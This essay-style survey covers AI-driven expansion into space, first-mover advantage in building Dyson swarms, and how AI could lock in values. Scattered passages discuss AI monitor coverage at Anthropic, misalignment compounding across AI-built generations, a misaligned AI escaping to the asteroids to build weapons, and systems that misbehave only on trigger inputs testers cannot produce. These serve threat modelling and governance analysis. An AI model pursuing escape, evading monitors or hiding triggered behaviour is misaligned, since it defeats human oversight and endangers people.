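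Human oversight of AI is already thin at Anthropic, where people work in the same offices and on the same networks as the machines. According to IT之家, one automated monitor checks agents' actions before they happen. In August it checked more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another monitor reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, go to a person. That may be enough if the monitors rank the transcripts well, but it means that noticing a mistake depends mostly on other AI systems.

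Warnings can also come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review in November, almost four months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

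Rapid growth could also concentrate power by letting one country outgrow all the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that even a dictator now depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, and that an automated army and civil service would remove this check. This second danger comes from automation rather than speed, since the army would be just as obedient if it took fifty years to build. But fifty years would give courts, legislatures and voters a chance to stop it that they might not have if it took two.

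The clearest change in kind comes from AI systems building their successors. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound through this process, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. If each generation has a 99 percent chance of passing on its makers' goals intact, the chance that the goals survive fifty generations is about 61 percent. A catastrophe could not come about this way while people designed every system themselves, so the risk is new, and it would be new even if humanity never left Earth. With expansion, the fiftieth generation might be the one that settles other planets.

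The main proposals for slowing AI self-improvement aim to give people time to examine each generation before it builds the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls for legal speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. He suggests that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for its own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, much less than the extra year or two that Amodei had argued could greatly reduce the risk. The delays were short because research continued with the previous frontier model, which was only slightly worse.

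Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Even a short delay has some value, since two months of testing might reveal a flaw before the next generation inherits it. But a delay of 126 days is shorter than a flight to Mars, and even a ten-year slowdown would be far shorter than the century or more that a Martian settlement needs. Delays this long could make the AI systems that people take into space safer, but they would not let people settle space before those systems exist.

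## Whether an early lead in the solar system could become permanent

If AI-run industry moves into space before people settle there, its first owner could be a government, a company or an AI system that nobody controls. That owner's lead might be permanent, because it could take the energy and raw material that a rival would need to catch up. Industrial leads on Earth, by contrast, have not lasted. Britain industrialised first, but other countries copied its machines and overtook it.

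### Three stages of competition

Stone, who opposes early interstellar travel, divides the contest for the long-term future into three stages. In the first, somebody could gain control of Earth through the most powerful AI or through self-replicating machines. If nobody does, the contest moves to the Sun's energy, which one actor could dominate by building a Dyson swarm. If several powers share the Sun, the last contest is for the galaxy, which one of them would win by reaching most other stars first.

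He guesses that the first stage will determine about 70 percent of the long-term future and the second about 30 percent, leaving almost nothing for the third. He thinks the contest for the Sun could begin within 5 to 20 years.

He imagines two rivals in about 2040 to explain why the Sun matters more than the stars. One sends a spacecraft to Alpha Centauri to build a swarm there, while the other builds a swarm at home. The first needs lasers to accelerate its craft and to slow it down on arrival. If the second dominated the solar system, it could block the beam, and the craft would fly past its destination. Rockets would avoid this problem, but the trip would probably take about a century. By then the rival at home could have used its swarm to launch probes at thousands of stars. Whoever controls the Sun's energy can therefore probably decide who leaves the solar system.

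The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 19 trillion times the average rate at which people use energy (about 2 × 10¹³ watts). A swarm that caught a tenth of a percent of the Sun's output would collect 19 billion times what people use now, or about 6 billion times if two-thirds were lost in conversion. Stone's figure of 700 million is too low, but the error does not affect his argument. Earth intercepts only about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so nobody confined to the planet could keep up by building more solar panels.

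### What a head start is worth

Suppose two actors each build solar collectors, use the power to build more, and double their collectors in the same length of time. The one that starts first will always have 2^(lead ÷ doubling time) times as many collectors as the other.

| Doubling time | Three-month lead | One-year lead | Four-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 times | 2 times | 16 times |
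| 6 months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 256 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 16 times | 65,536 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 4,096 times | 280 trillion times |

The ratio stays the same however long both keep growing. If the doubling time is a year, a one-year lead leaves the follower with a third of the total, which is probably enough to defend itself. If the doubling time is a month, the same lead leaves the follower with about one part in 4,000. McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas complain in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain* that military planners often assume an advantage in moving first without saying what they mean by it. The formula gives one exact definition, under which a lead measured in years means little without the doubling time.

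Nobody knows how long each doubling would take. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed five years to turn each batch of rock into working collectors, but Stone thinks machines run by advanced AI might need only days or weeks. A mining colony of a million tonnes would have to double about 48 times to match Mercury's mass. That would take 48 years at one doubling a year and four years at one a month, if the machines could get rid of their heat.

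Stone rebuilt Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation, using asteroids instead of Mercury and adding the cost of refining the material. Once the feedback begins, the first mover's collecting area grows about 80-fold in four years, which implies a doubling time of seven to eight months. If a country or a wealthy company spent $500 million to start the process, a rival that noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. A year after that, it would have to spend $75 billion. Growth in his model slows, with the area less than doubling in the fifth year, so the simple formula would exaggerate the value of a longer lead. Nobody else can check the model because Stone has not published it, partly out of concern that it would reveal that swarms are easier to build than people think.

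A cost of forty billion dollars would not stop a large country. SpaceX alone raised $85 billion when it went public (LaRivee and Petit, *In space, everyone can hear you stream*, 2026). Getting the hardware into orbit might be harder. If half the money paid for launches at $100 a kilogram, the rival would have to lift 200,000 tonnes, or about 1,300 loads of 150 tonnes on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. American site approvals allowed 145 Starship launches a year when Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) appeared. At that rate, the launches would take nine years, and the leader would keep growing during that time.

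The first mover would gain even more if nobody noticed. Stone suggests that it could pose as an asteroid-mining company and claim that its collectors only powered its mines. Collectors a few millimetres thick would be almost invisible from Earth when edge-on, and the Sun's glare would hide work on the far side of the solar system. He gives this plan only about a 20 percent chance of working, and even then not for long. A critic replied that most of the necessary technology has not been built, and that developing it would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which is "the opposite of discreet". This objection seems right for the next decade or two. It is less reassuring if a large mining industry already exists, because the change from mining to building a swarm might then look like ordinary growth.

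Limits to growth can erase a lead or make it permanent, depending on which limit the actors reach. If each has its own territory and both reach the limits of technology, the leader stops growing first and the follower later catches up. But if they mine the same asteroids, each permanently keeps the share it has taken by the time the material runs out. With a one-year lead, the leader would end up with two-thirds of the material if both actors doubled in size every year, and 99.98 percent if they doubled every month.

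Sharing technology helps the follower only while there is material left. Suppose the leader is 16 times as large as the follower and doubles every twelve months, while the follower copies the leader's machines, improves them and doubles every nine. The follower gains one doubling on the leader every three years, so it closes the gap of four doublings in twelve years. If the leader has used up the asteroids by the tenth year, the follower cannot catch up.

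### Whether Earth would decide the contest first

Growth might also accelerate, and a lead would then widen by itself. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through its economy alone. His argument depends on the industrial feedback loop that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, in which AI and robots do all human work. He notes that most economists do not expect a large acceleration.

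His simplest model is Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k sets the pace of growth. In this model, an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose one group of countries starts with 60 percent of world output and another with 40 percent, and they do not trade. The larger group's output starts at 1.5 times the smaller group's, reaches 6 times when the larger group has grown tenfold, and reaches 51 times when it has grown a hundredfold.

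Trade makes it harder for a single country to make its lead permanent. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that the leader needs more than half of world output. He thinks the United States might reach that share, since a rise like Britain's in the industrial revolution would take it to about 70 percent. Together with its allies, it already has more than half.

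Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously as an objection. The leader has to invent things that everyone else can copy, and its own companies want to sell them. For example, American AI systems might instruct workers building robots in German factories, and those robots would then be in Germany. Stopping such sales would make the leader poorer for a time and require unusual discipline. Davidson can imagine a country doing this if a small group seized control of its government, or if an alliance extended today's export controls on AI chips. He is unsure whether one country could get above 90 percent.

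Davidson treats space as a supply of resources that nobody owns. If a country with 90 percent of world output stayed on Earth, it would eventually run out of new technology to discover, and the others would catch up. If it took 90 percent of the solar system while it was ahead, its temporary lead in technology would become a permanent lead in resources. It would need no special advantage in space, because 90 percent would only match its share of world output. A country with 60 percent of world output might take just 60 percent of the new resources, especially if its rivals saw what was at stake. It could reach 90 percent only if the first country to arrive could take far more than its share, and Davidson leaves open whether that is possible.

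Davidson doubted that the second of Stone's three stages adds much. He guessed that Earth has room for so much growth that a leader could dominate everyone else before leaving the planet. Waste heat limits growth on Earth, which allows a rough test of his guess. MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation implies that Earth would become dangerously hot at about 5,000 times present energy use. If output rose in step with energy, the larger group in the example would by then be about 4,200 times as large as the smaller one. Davidson's doubt therefore looks justified on his own model, provided that technology does not leak.

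If technology does leak, several powers would probably reach space at comparable strength, and Stone's second stage would matter a great deal. Even if one country had won on Earth, resources in space would affect how long its dominance lasted. A leader confined to Earth might hold on for a while by producing most of the heat the planet can tolerate, but its rivals could escape that limit by moving their industry into space. A leader that already held the asteroids could stop them. Expansion would then remove a way to recover from a bad outcome, which would change the nature of the risk whether the leader was a dictatorship or a misaligned AI.

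### Rivals who start at the same time, and an AI that starts alone

One critic objected to Stone that no capable power would accept a year's delay when industry doubles every month, because it would fall too far behind. The critic argued that anyone able to build self-replicating factories in space could also build them on Earth, and that every power with the technology would start growing as soon as it could. If two rivals started a month apart at that growth rate, the leader would be only twice as large as the other.

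Stone answered that a country far behind on Earth might gamble on space while its rivals competed at home. It might already own mines and factories in orbit, or make an investment that others would consider recklessly large. His answer works best if the leading powers misjudge the value of space. They have less excuse now that people discuss the possibility openly, but governments do not always act on what they read. Stone also admits that if he controlled a Dyson swarm and somebody on Earth had a much more intelligent AI, he would be the one to worry.

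The objection assumes that everyone with the technology wants to expand. Suppose governments and companies keep their most capable AI systems on Earth to protect people and don't let them build in space. A misaligned AI that escaped to the asteroids would have no competitors there. With enough energy, it could build a laser with a beam wider than Earth or steer a large asteroid into the planet, and a defensive AI without resources in space might be unable to stop either. To be safe, defenders would have to control enough resources to defeat any weapon somebody could make from the rest. They might manage this on a single planet by holding most of the industry, but it is much harder when nearly all the energy in the solar system is unclaimed.

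At first, however, Earth would have the advantage. A giant laser or a thin solar collector is easy to break, and a projectile is far easier to build than the structure it destroys. The escaped AI would also start small. Suppose it has a millionth of Earth's industry and doubles it every month. If Earth's industry hardly grows, the AI overtakes it in 20 months. If Earth's industry also doubles every month, the AI doesn't start to catch up until Earth reaches its heat limit, about twelve months later, and then needs another 20 months. In that case, defenders would have nearly three years to find and destroy it.

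While all industry is on Earth, keeping a dangerous AI out of factories and power stations would remove most of the threat. Once machines can reproduce in space, a single undetected escape could undo that success years later, so defenders would need telescopes and weapons well beyond Earth even if nobody wanted to live there.

### Rockets, interceptors and computers in orbit

No industry reproduces itself in space today, so every tonne has to be launched from Earth, and whoever has the best rockets has the lead. In Forethought's November podcast *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), Parrack and Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is in regular service. The field is more open now. The investment firm a16z counts 14 organisations that successfully launched more than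 one orbital rocket in 2025, six of them Chinese and four American. However, this count does not measure how much each organisation lifted, and a single Starship should carry at least 150 tonnes.

Forethought estimates that flying each stage of SpaceX's Starship ten times would bring the cost of launch down from today's price of about $1,500 a kilogram to about $93. By early 2026, Starship had flown 11 times, and SpaceX had caught its lower stage and flown one a second time, but it had never recovered the upper stage for another flight. Forethought puts SpaceX's closest competitors three to five years behind. China's Long March 9, which would carry a similar load, is unlikely to fly before 2030. One reader of Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space* gave less than a 5 percent chance that the cost would fall to $100 a kilogram by 2032. Even so, the American government aims to support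 more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030, according to *White House Targets Support for 1,000 Launches Per Year by 2030* (Jewett, 2026).

A country with such a lead might try to keep others out. The United States plans to put interceptors in orbit as part of Golden Dome, a missile-defence system. A rocket carrying a satellite climbs much as a missile does, so a weapon that can hit one early in flight could probably hit the other. Parrack and Davidson consider whether the United States could use its position to "pull up the ladder" behind it. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it. Cost may also limit the system. In Defense Daily's *Guetlein On Golden Dome*, the general in charge warns against bankrupting the nation to protect it.

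Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites, and some are already preparing. The Space Review describes leaked documents about a Russian and Chinese partnership to jam, hack or destroy Starlink, SpaceX's network of communications satellites. One Chinese presentation proposed cheap weapons that could each destroy many satellites, faster than SpaceX could replace them. A lead in rockets is much easier to contest than a lead in self-replicating factories, because the leader's satellites are fragile and their replacements all launch from a few known sites.

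SpaceX owns the AI company xAI, so one firm controls both a leading AI developer and the only rocket likely to launch computers cheaply in large numbers. If orbit became the cheapest place to run AI, other developers would have to buy launches from a competitor. Davidson has considered whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would need to start with a monopoly on the best AI and perhaps $1 trillion of machines and buildings, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Nine doublings would bring its total to $512 trillion. That would take nine months if it doubled every month, but he expects each doubling to take closer to a year at first, and the company would probably lose its monopoly within nine years. He considers the outcome unlikely but plausible, and is somewhat less sceptical than when he first wrote about it.

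SpaceX has asked the American communications regulator, the FCC, to approve up to a million satellites for computing in orbit, between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up, according to the FCC's notice *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The notice quotes SpaceX as calling the system the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses the full power of its star. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed in March, gives the purpose as meeting demand for AI computing. The FCC approved part of the plan in November and deferred the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026).

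The computers in orbit so far are small. Forethought reports that China's Three-Body constellation of 12 satellites has run Qwen3, a language model from Alibaba, and that the company Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one Nvidia AI chip in 2025. Unless AI itself brings about a drastic change, Forethought does not expect orbit to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, though it might hold most new capacity during the following decade. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, questions whether large data centres can keep cool in space and notes that SpaceX relied on the idea of orbital data centres when it sold its shares. Forethought calculates that cooling would make up only 2 to 5 percent of the cost, but nobody has yet flown the kind of radiators it assumes at that scale.

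In Forethought's fast scenario, computing in orbit uses 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030. That is equal to only about half a percent of the power people use now, and it would have to double about 42 more times to reach a tenth of a percent of the Sun's output. Satellites built on Earth also cannot start the feedback in Stone's model, but they could help their owner work towards it by earning money for rockets and giving its engineers practice in running many machines that nobody can visit for repairs.

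### Who may take what

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space by declaring sovereignty over a place, using it or occupying it. Lawyers disagree about whether this also forbids mining. An American law of 2015 lets companies own what they extract from asteroids, and the Artemis Accords, a set of principles agreed between the United States and dozens of other countries, also accept mining. Japan's Hayabusa2 mission and America's OSIRIS-REx brought back asteroid samples, and few people objected when the two countries kept them. No rule limits how much sunlight anyone may collect. Stone concludes that building a Dyson swarm to seize power would currently be legal, since each step, from mining rock to collecting light, has a precedent.

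Without claiming territory, a swarm's owner could mine an asteroid until nothing was left, or shade its rivals by placing its collectors nearer the Sun. Stone expects that rivals would then keep moving closer to the Sun until their equipment could not withstand the heat, and that the best design would win.

Existing licences do little to prevent this because they reward speed. SpaceX had asked for an exemption from the usual satellite launch deadlines. The November approval requires it to have the first satellite in orbit by November 2033 and all of them by November 2040, according to *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026). Such deadlines stop companies from hoarding unused permissions, which makes sense for radio frequencies. Applying the same principle to asteroids would push every company to start digging as early as it could.

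Stone wants more cautious and inclusive rules for asteroid mining, manufacturing in space and solar power from orbit, because he expects them to become the basis of the rules for a swarm. Tokos wants the United States to work with other countries on space governance and to take anticompetitive behaviour by the largest companies seriously. Parrack and Davidson suggest that launch dominance could shape a bargain between the United States and China even if there is never a race in space. The United States has the most to offer before its rivals have good rockets, but that may also be when it feels the least need for a bargain.

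Permanent rules are risky because an authority strong enough to stop everyone from expanding could become the lasting monopoly it was meant to prevent. An expiry date would reduce that danger. A treaty might ban self-replicating factories in space for twenty years and lapse unless its members renewed it. A conditional rule could allow mining but require any company with more than a fixed share of the collectors in orbit around the Sun to admit inspectors or stop growing. The faster collectors multiplied, the more often inspections would be needed. Yearly visits would be enough if collectors doubled every year. If they doubled every month, a company with a thousandth of its rivals' capacity at one yearly inspection could have about four times their capacity by the next, assuming the rivals had not grown.

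## Whether AI could fix values across many star systems

An owner who held most of the Sun's energy for a million years might not want the same things throughout. Rulers die, their successors disagree with them, and parliaments repeal earlier laws. Lukas Finnveden, one of Stone's critics, and his co-authors Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could end this kind of change. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. With AGI, they think, people could build an institution that would pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

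This argument concerns what a rich and determined group could build, not whether any group will want to build it. But if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state that it never leaves, it will almost certainly enter one eventually, for the same reason that small risks of a galaxy-wide catastrophe add up.

### Lock-in and path-dependence

Finnveden and colleagues define an event as locking in some feature of the long-run future if there is notable uncertainty about that feature before the event, but afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has more than a trivial chance. These chances are the ones an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations, so a feature can be locked in even if we don't know how it will turn out. In global value lock-in, everyone with power holds values from a much-reduced range and will very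 probably never adopt any others.

Human extinction is a lock-in event by this definition. Another of their examples could not happen on a single planet. If many independent groups send settlers in different directions, it may become permanently impossible to coordinate them all. That would rule out every future in which humanity acts together, even though nobody had fixed any values.

Ord described lock-in as the point at which key aspects of the future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because its meaning depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change. A ruler who has altered his own mind so that he never wants reform could still, in a sense, order it. They admit that their own definition also has a drawback, since it doesn't distinguish a society that rashly freezes today's opinions from a thoughtful one that has finished changing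 its mind.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill prefers the idea of path-dependence, which is broader than lock-in, though he sees no sharp line between the two. He is interested in early events that could easily have gone otherwise, and whose effects last for a meaningful part of civilisation's lifetime and predictably make it better or worse. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world after the invention of superintelligence, its form of government might change many times over the following millennia, but which country had won could still matter.

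### Copying a goal without errors

The first of the argument's three steps is to preserve information about the goal. Writing does this badly because, for example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that a new technology creates. An AGI could spend years learning what the founders of an institution meant, including in difficult cases, and the institution could then store the entire AGI.

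Stored data decays, but copying can repair it. Suppose that each bit, a single 0 or 1, has a one in a hundred billion chance of flipping on any given day. After a billion years a single copy is useless, because the average bit has flipped three or four times. Suppose instead that a computer keeps three copies of every bit and each night resets all three to the majority value. A bit goes permanently wrong only if two of its copies flip on the same day. In a petabyte of data (8 × 10¹⁵ bits), that would happen about 900,000 times in a billion years. With five copies, three would have to flip on the same day, and the chance of even one permanent error in the whole petabyte falls to about one in 34,000.

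The calculation assumes that machines replace worn-out hardware and that the errors are independent. A meteorite that hit the computer would destroy all five copies at once, so the institution would also need copies elsewhere. These are ordinary engineering problems, and Finnveden and colleagues consider this step solid.

### Reloading the original

The second step is to carry out the goal. Institutions today have to delegate to people, who have ambitions of their own. AGI systems could do all the work instead if they were aligned, but nobody yet knows how to align them reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving an easier alignment problem than the one AI companies face, and they expect people could solve it with enough time and money. Human-level systems would be enough, and they would not have to compete with more capable unaligned systems, because a dominant institution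 could ban those.

An AI that runs anything has to learn, and learning might change its values even if the original version is stored perfectly. The proposed remedy is to keep that original and reload it. For an important decision, the institution starts several fresh copies, gives each the evidence in a different order and compares their conclusions. It resets its routine AI workers often. Copies with less exposure to the problem supervise systems that need long experience, such as AI research engineers, and must approve each new design. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

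Reloading would prevent the steady build-up of errors that Anthropic fears when AI systems build their successors. In the earlier example, goals were passed down fifty generations with a 1 percent risk of alteration each time. If the original examined every new generation and caught 99 of every 100 altered ones, the chance that the goals survive would rise from 61 to 99.5 percent. Over 10,000 generations it would still be only 37 percent, so an institution meant to last millions of years would need far better checks, or would have to stop replacing its AI systems.

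The third step is to prevent disruption by anyone or anything else. Here Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Natural disasters would pose little threat to it, since asteroids and volcanic eruptions endanger the whole planet mainly by blocking sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power. Hostile people would be more of a problem, but the institution could afford to watch them. Using computing power roughly equal to a human brain's to watch one person constantly would have cost about $88,000 a year at the 2022 rental price of about $10 an hour, and would cost under $900 if that price fell a hundredfold. They suspect that much less surveillance would be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for space without permission.

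They regard the third step as solid but are less certain of the second, because nobody can list every possible source of drift. Overall, leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They are most confident about stability for a few million years on Earth, because a society willing to give up all progress could manage that.

### What other stars would add

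A tyranny that spread to other stars could last for trillions of years. Complex life on Earth will die out in one to two billion years as the Sun grows brighter, and the Sun will probably swallow the planet several billion years later, so a tyranny that never left Earth would end by then at the latest.

Backups in other star systems would also be beyond the reach of any local disaster. Suppose that an accident destroys the institution's archive in each system once every million years on average, and that a replacement takes a century to arrive by radio. An institution in one system would last about a million years. With archives in three systems, the chance that all three would be missing at the same time at any point in a billion years is about one in 33,000. As with refuges for people, backups protect only against separate accidents, because an enemy could attack all three archives.

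Signal delay makes central command impossible across star systems. On a single planet, an institution with a complicated goal would do best to have one source of interpretation, so that everybody followed the same rulings. Officials at other stars would wait years or millennia for a ruling from Earth. Finnveden and colleagues think values could stay locked in despite this delay. Each expedition would carry a copy of the original AI judge, and identical copies given the same facts would reach the same verdict without communicating. Judges at different stars would see different facts, so their rulings would diverge somewhat, but the founders could write a procedure in advance for settling the differences when two branches met.

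This answer does not account for the number of judges. If each star system had only a one in a billion chance per century of drifting past all its own checks, about a hundred systems would still do so every century in a galaxy of 100 billion settled systems. Neighbours could correct them if attack were easy. But if star systems are easy to defend, the advantage that keeps conquerors out would also protect the systems that had drifted. A locked-in galaxy might therefore have a few independent areas that slowly multiplied.

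People who opposed a permanent world government could not escape it on Earth, but with a spaceship they might found their own civilisation and one day threaten the old one. To prevent this, the government would have to stop anyone from leaving until it had claimed everything they could reach. Values are therefore much easier to lock in before expansion than after it. A regime that fixed its values on Earth could spread them with every probe it sent out, but one that tried to impose them on a thousand independent star systems would probably fail.

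MacAskill imagines probes that build radio telescopes when they arrive, to receive further instructions. This would let settlers benefit from anything people on Earth learned after the launch. It would also expose them to whatever went wrong there. Settlers who ignored the messages would keep the values they had at launch.

### What could fix values on Earth alone

Most of the mechanisms that MacAskill describes would work even if nobody ever left the planet.

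| Mechanism | How it would make values last | Whether it works on Earth alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enforced institutions | AI systems interpret a constitution and compel obedience to it | Yes |
| Immortality | The same people or digital minds never have to hand over power | Yes |
| Designed successors | Each generation chooses the preferences of the next | Yes |
| Self-modification | People make their own beliefs unshakeable | Yes |
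| Technological maturity | No new invention upsets the balance of power | Yes |
| Concentrated power | Rulers face no competitor who might replace or influence them | Yes, until rivals can leave |
| Defence-dominance | The first owner of a star system can keep it | No, in the form that involves stars |

He illustrates immortality with Stalin, who could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself if he had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s. With designed successors, a ruler would not need even these copies or a secret police, because the population would be created to love him. Designed successors could also fix the values of a society that had no dictator. Max Planck thought science advances when older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents who chose their children's opinions would stop it, even if they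 meant well.

A regime could become permanent in stages. A government that is secure for ten years can use them to secure itself for the next twenty, and use those twenty to prepare for the following forty. MacAskill calls the point at which this process sustains itself "lock-in escape velocity". Longer periods are not enough by themselves. If a regime has a 10 percent chance of falling in each period, it has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten of these doubling periods, or about 10,000 years, and will eventually fall. If the chance of falling also halves each period, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of lasting for ever. Nearly all the risk comes in the early periods, so opponents would have to act while the regime still looked temporary.

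MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. This estimate is his own judgement, not the result of a model. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a fall of a third would narrow the typical spread of outcomes by only about 18 percent. On this view, most of the future would still be undecided in 2100. He and Guive Assadi write in Forethought's *Against Maxipok* that lock-in or some other lasting path-dependence this century is at least as likely as extinction.

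If he is right about the timing, much of the lock-in would happen on Earth before anyone reached another star. Expansion would then make the lock-in last much longer and cover much more. Expansion would change the nature of the risk mainly by removing Earth's natural time limit and by scattering people whom nobody could bring back together.

### Whether a mind would keep its goals

Present-day AI systems do drift. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes language-model agents whose behaviour changes over long interactions without retraining, because shared memory feeds earlier changes into later decisions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals. In the experiments of *Drift No More?* (2025), however, drift levelled off, and simple reminders of the goal reduced it.

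Long conversations are weak evidence about what would happen over a million years, but these findings fit the case for reloading fairly well, because restarting a model without its accumulated context removes the drift that context caused. Drift caused by learning is harder to undo, since an AI that forgot everything it had learned could not run a civilisation.

Keeping an AI's values fixed would be simple if its goals were stored in a separate file that learning never changed. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AI's might be too. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson sees many good reasons to doubt that AGIs will have separable values. Finnveden and colleagues accept this possibility, so they rely on supervision and resets.

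Even a perfectly stored goal can contain unclear concepts. An AI ordered to protect human beings would have to decide whether a digital copy of a person counts as one. Fresh copies of the original AI might disagree, and error-correcting codes could not settle which was right. The institution could choose a safe but second-rate option and keep its systems from revisiting the question. A more cautious institution could forbid philosophy altogether, or halt technology so that new questions never came up. This would probably work, but an institution that halted technology too early could never leave Earth and would not outlast the planet. An institution that kept thinking might find that its values converged with everyone else's, in which case people could not lock in whatever values they liked.

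If AI stays at human level, the examiners can be as capable as the systems they examine. If it keeps improving, the original system and other examiners fall behind, and the institution would have to improve the AI in small steps and have several testers examine each slightly stronger version. An altered system might also behave well except when it saw an input that the testers could not produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to find. Finnveden and colleagues would put a system under supervision whenever such an input appeared, and would read its internal computations for signs of bad intent. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to fund such tools could develop good enough ones. The safest choice is to stop improving the AI. Lock-in would therefore be weakest during the sort of rapid self-improvement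 that MacAskill expects to bring it about.

### History, competition and aliens

Many rulers have wanted their regimes to last forever, but none has succeeded. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Japan suppressed guns almost completely until an American fleet arrived in 1853. Finnveden and colleagues reply that such regimes failed because of foreign interference, the death of leaders, new technology or rebellion, and that a world government with loyal AI could remove all these causes.

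The evidence they cite on how much leaders' deaths matter is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If so, most dictators lose power for other reasons, and immortality would extend their rule little unless AI also protected them from coups.

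Hanson points out that companies, cities and nations can last indefinitely but often change their values, and that software "rots" too. The institutions are imperfect precedents because none of them could bring back its founders to check what it was doing. His point about software is stronger. Programs fail largely because the systems around them change, and an institution in a changing world would have the same problem.

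MacAskill has compared present society to molten glass that will one day cool and set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, disputes his view that history tends to be malleable early on and rigid later. MacAskill's more recent case depends less on this pattern. He observes that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball still ends up in one slot. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from past change that change will continue forever, but it doesn't show that history will settle in the same way.

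A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked whether natural selection would still operate among several immortal institutions with conflicting values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that selection might hardly matter, because AI systems could be equally good at gathering resources whatever their goals. This argument seems less convincing while there are free stars, because a group content with one star will leave the rest to groups that want as many as possible. Competition would therefore favour expansionist values until no free stars were left, and lock-in might then preserve whatever values had become dominant.

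Aliens are the most likely outside threat. Hanson expects any power that dominated Earth's civilisation to meet grabby aliens in roughly a billion years, so he doesn't think permanent control is at issue. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens could end an otherwise stable order, unless occupied territory is too hard to invade. This objection limits claims that an order could last trillions of years, but it hardly affects the practical concern, since a billion years is more than 3,000 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Any regime that survived for about 150 billion years would be safe from outsiders, because the expansion of space would by then have cut its group of galaxies off from all others.

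### An AI, a dictator or a constitution

The consequences depend on whose values last. Finnveden and colleagues do not discuss whether a misaligned AI could build a stable institution after a takeover. People would have lost control of such an AI's goals because they could not reliably pass on their own, and the AI might be no better at passing its goals to more capable successors. Because it could copy itself exactly, its safest course would be to spread without improving. If it improved anyway, the galaxy might end up with values that neither people nor the first AI had chosen.

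Aligned AI would make a human dictator's task easier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that AI supporters, unlike human ones, could be permanently loyal. A dictator could in principle step down or have a change of heart, but MacAskill doubts that this would happen often, because a dictator never has to listen to an opposing argument. He adds that people who seize power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and might torture enemies for entertainment. A human dictatorship could therefore be worse than rule by an AI with no interest in people, which would have no reason to torture them.

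Good institutions would use much the same tools. A constitution might allow changes to basic rights only through a few approved routes, such as voting or moral reflection. Two countries could also have their armies of AI systems enforce a shared treaty, if each could verify what the other's machines would do. Forethought's plan for a nightwatchman on every probe is a narrow version of this idea.

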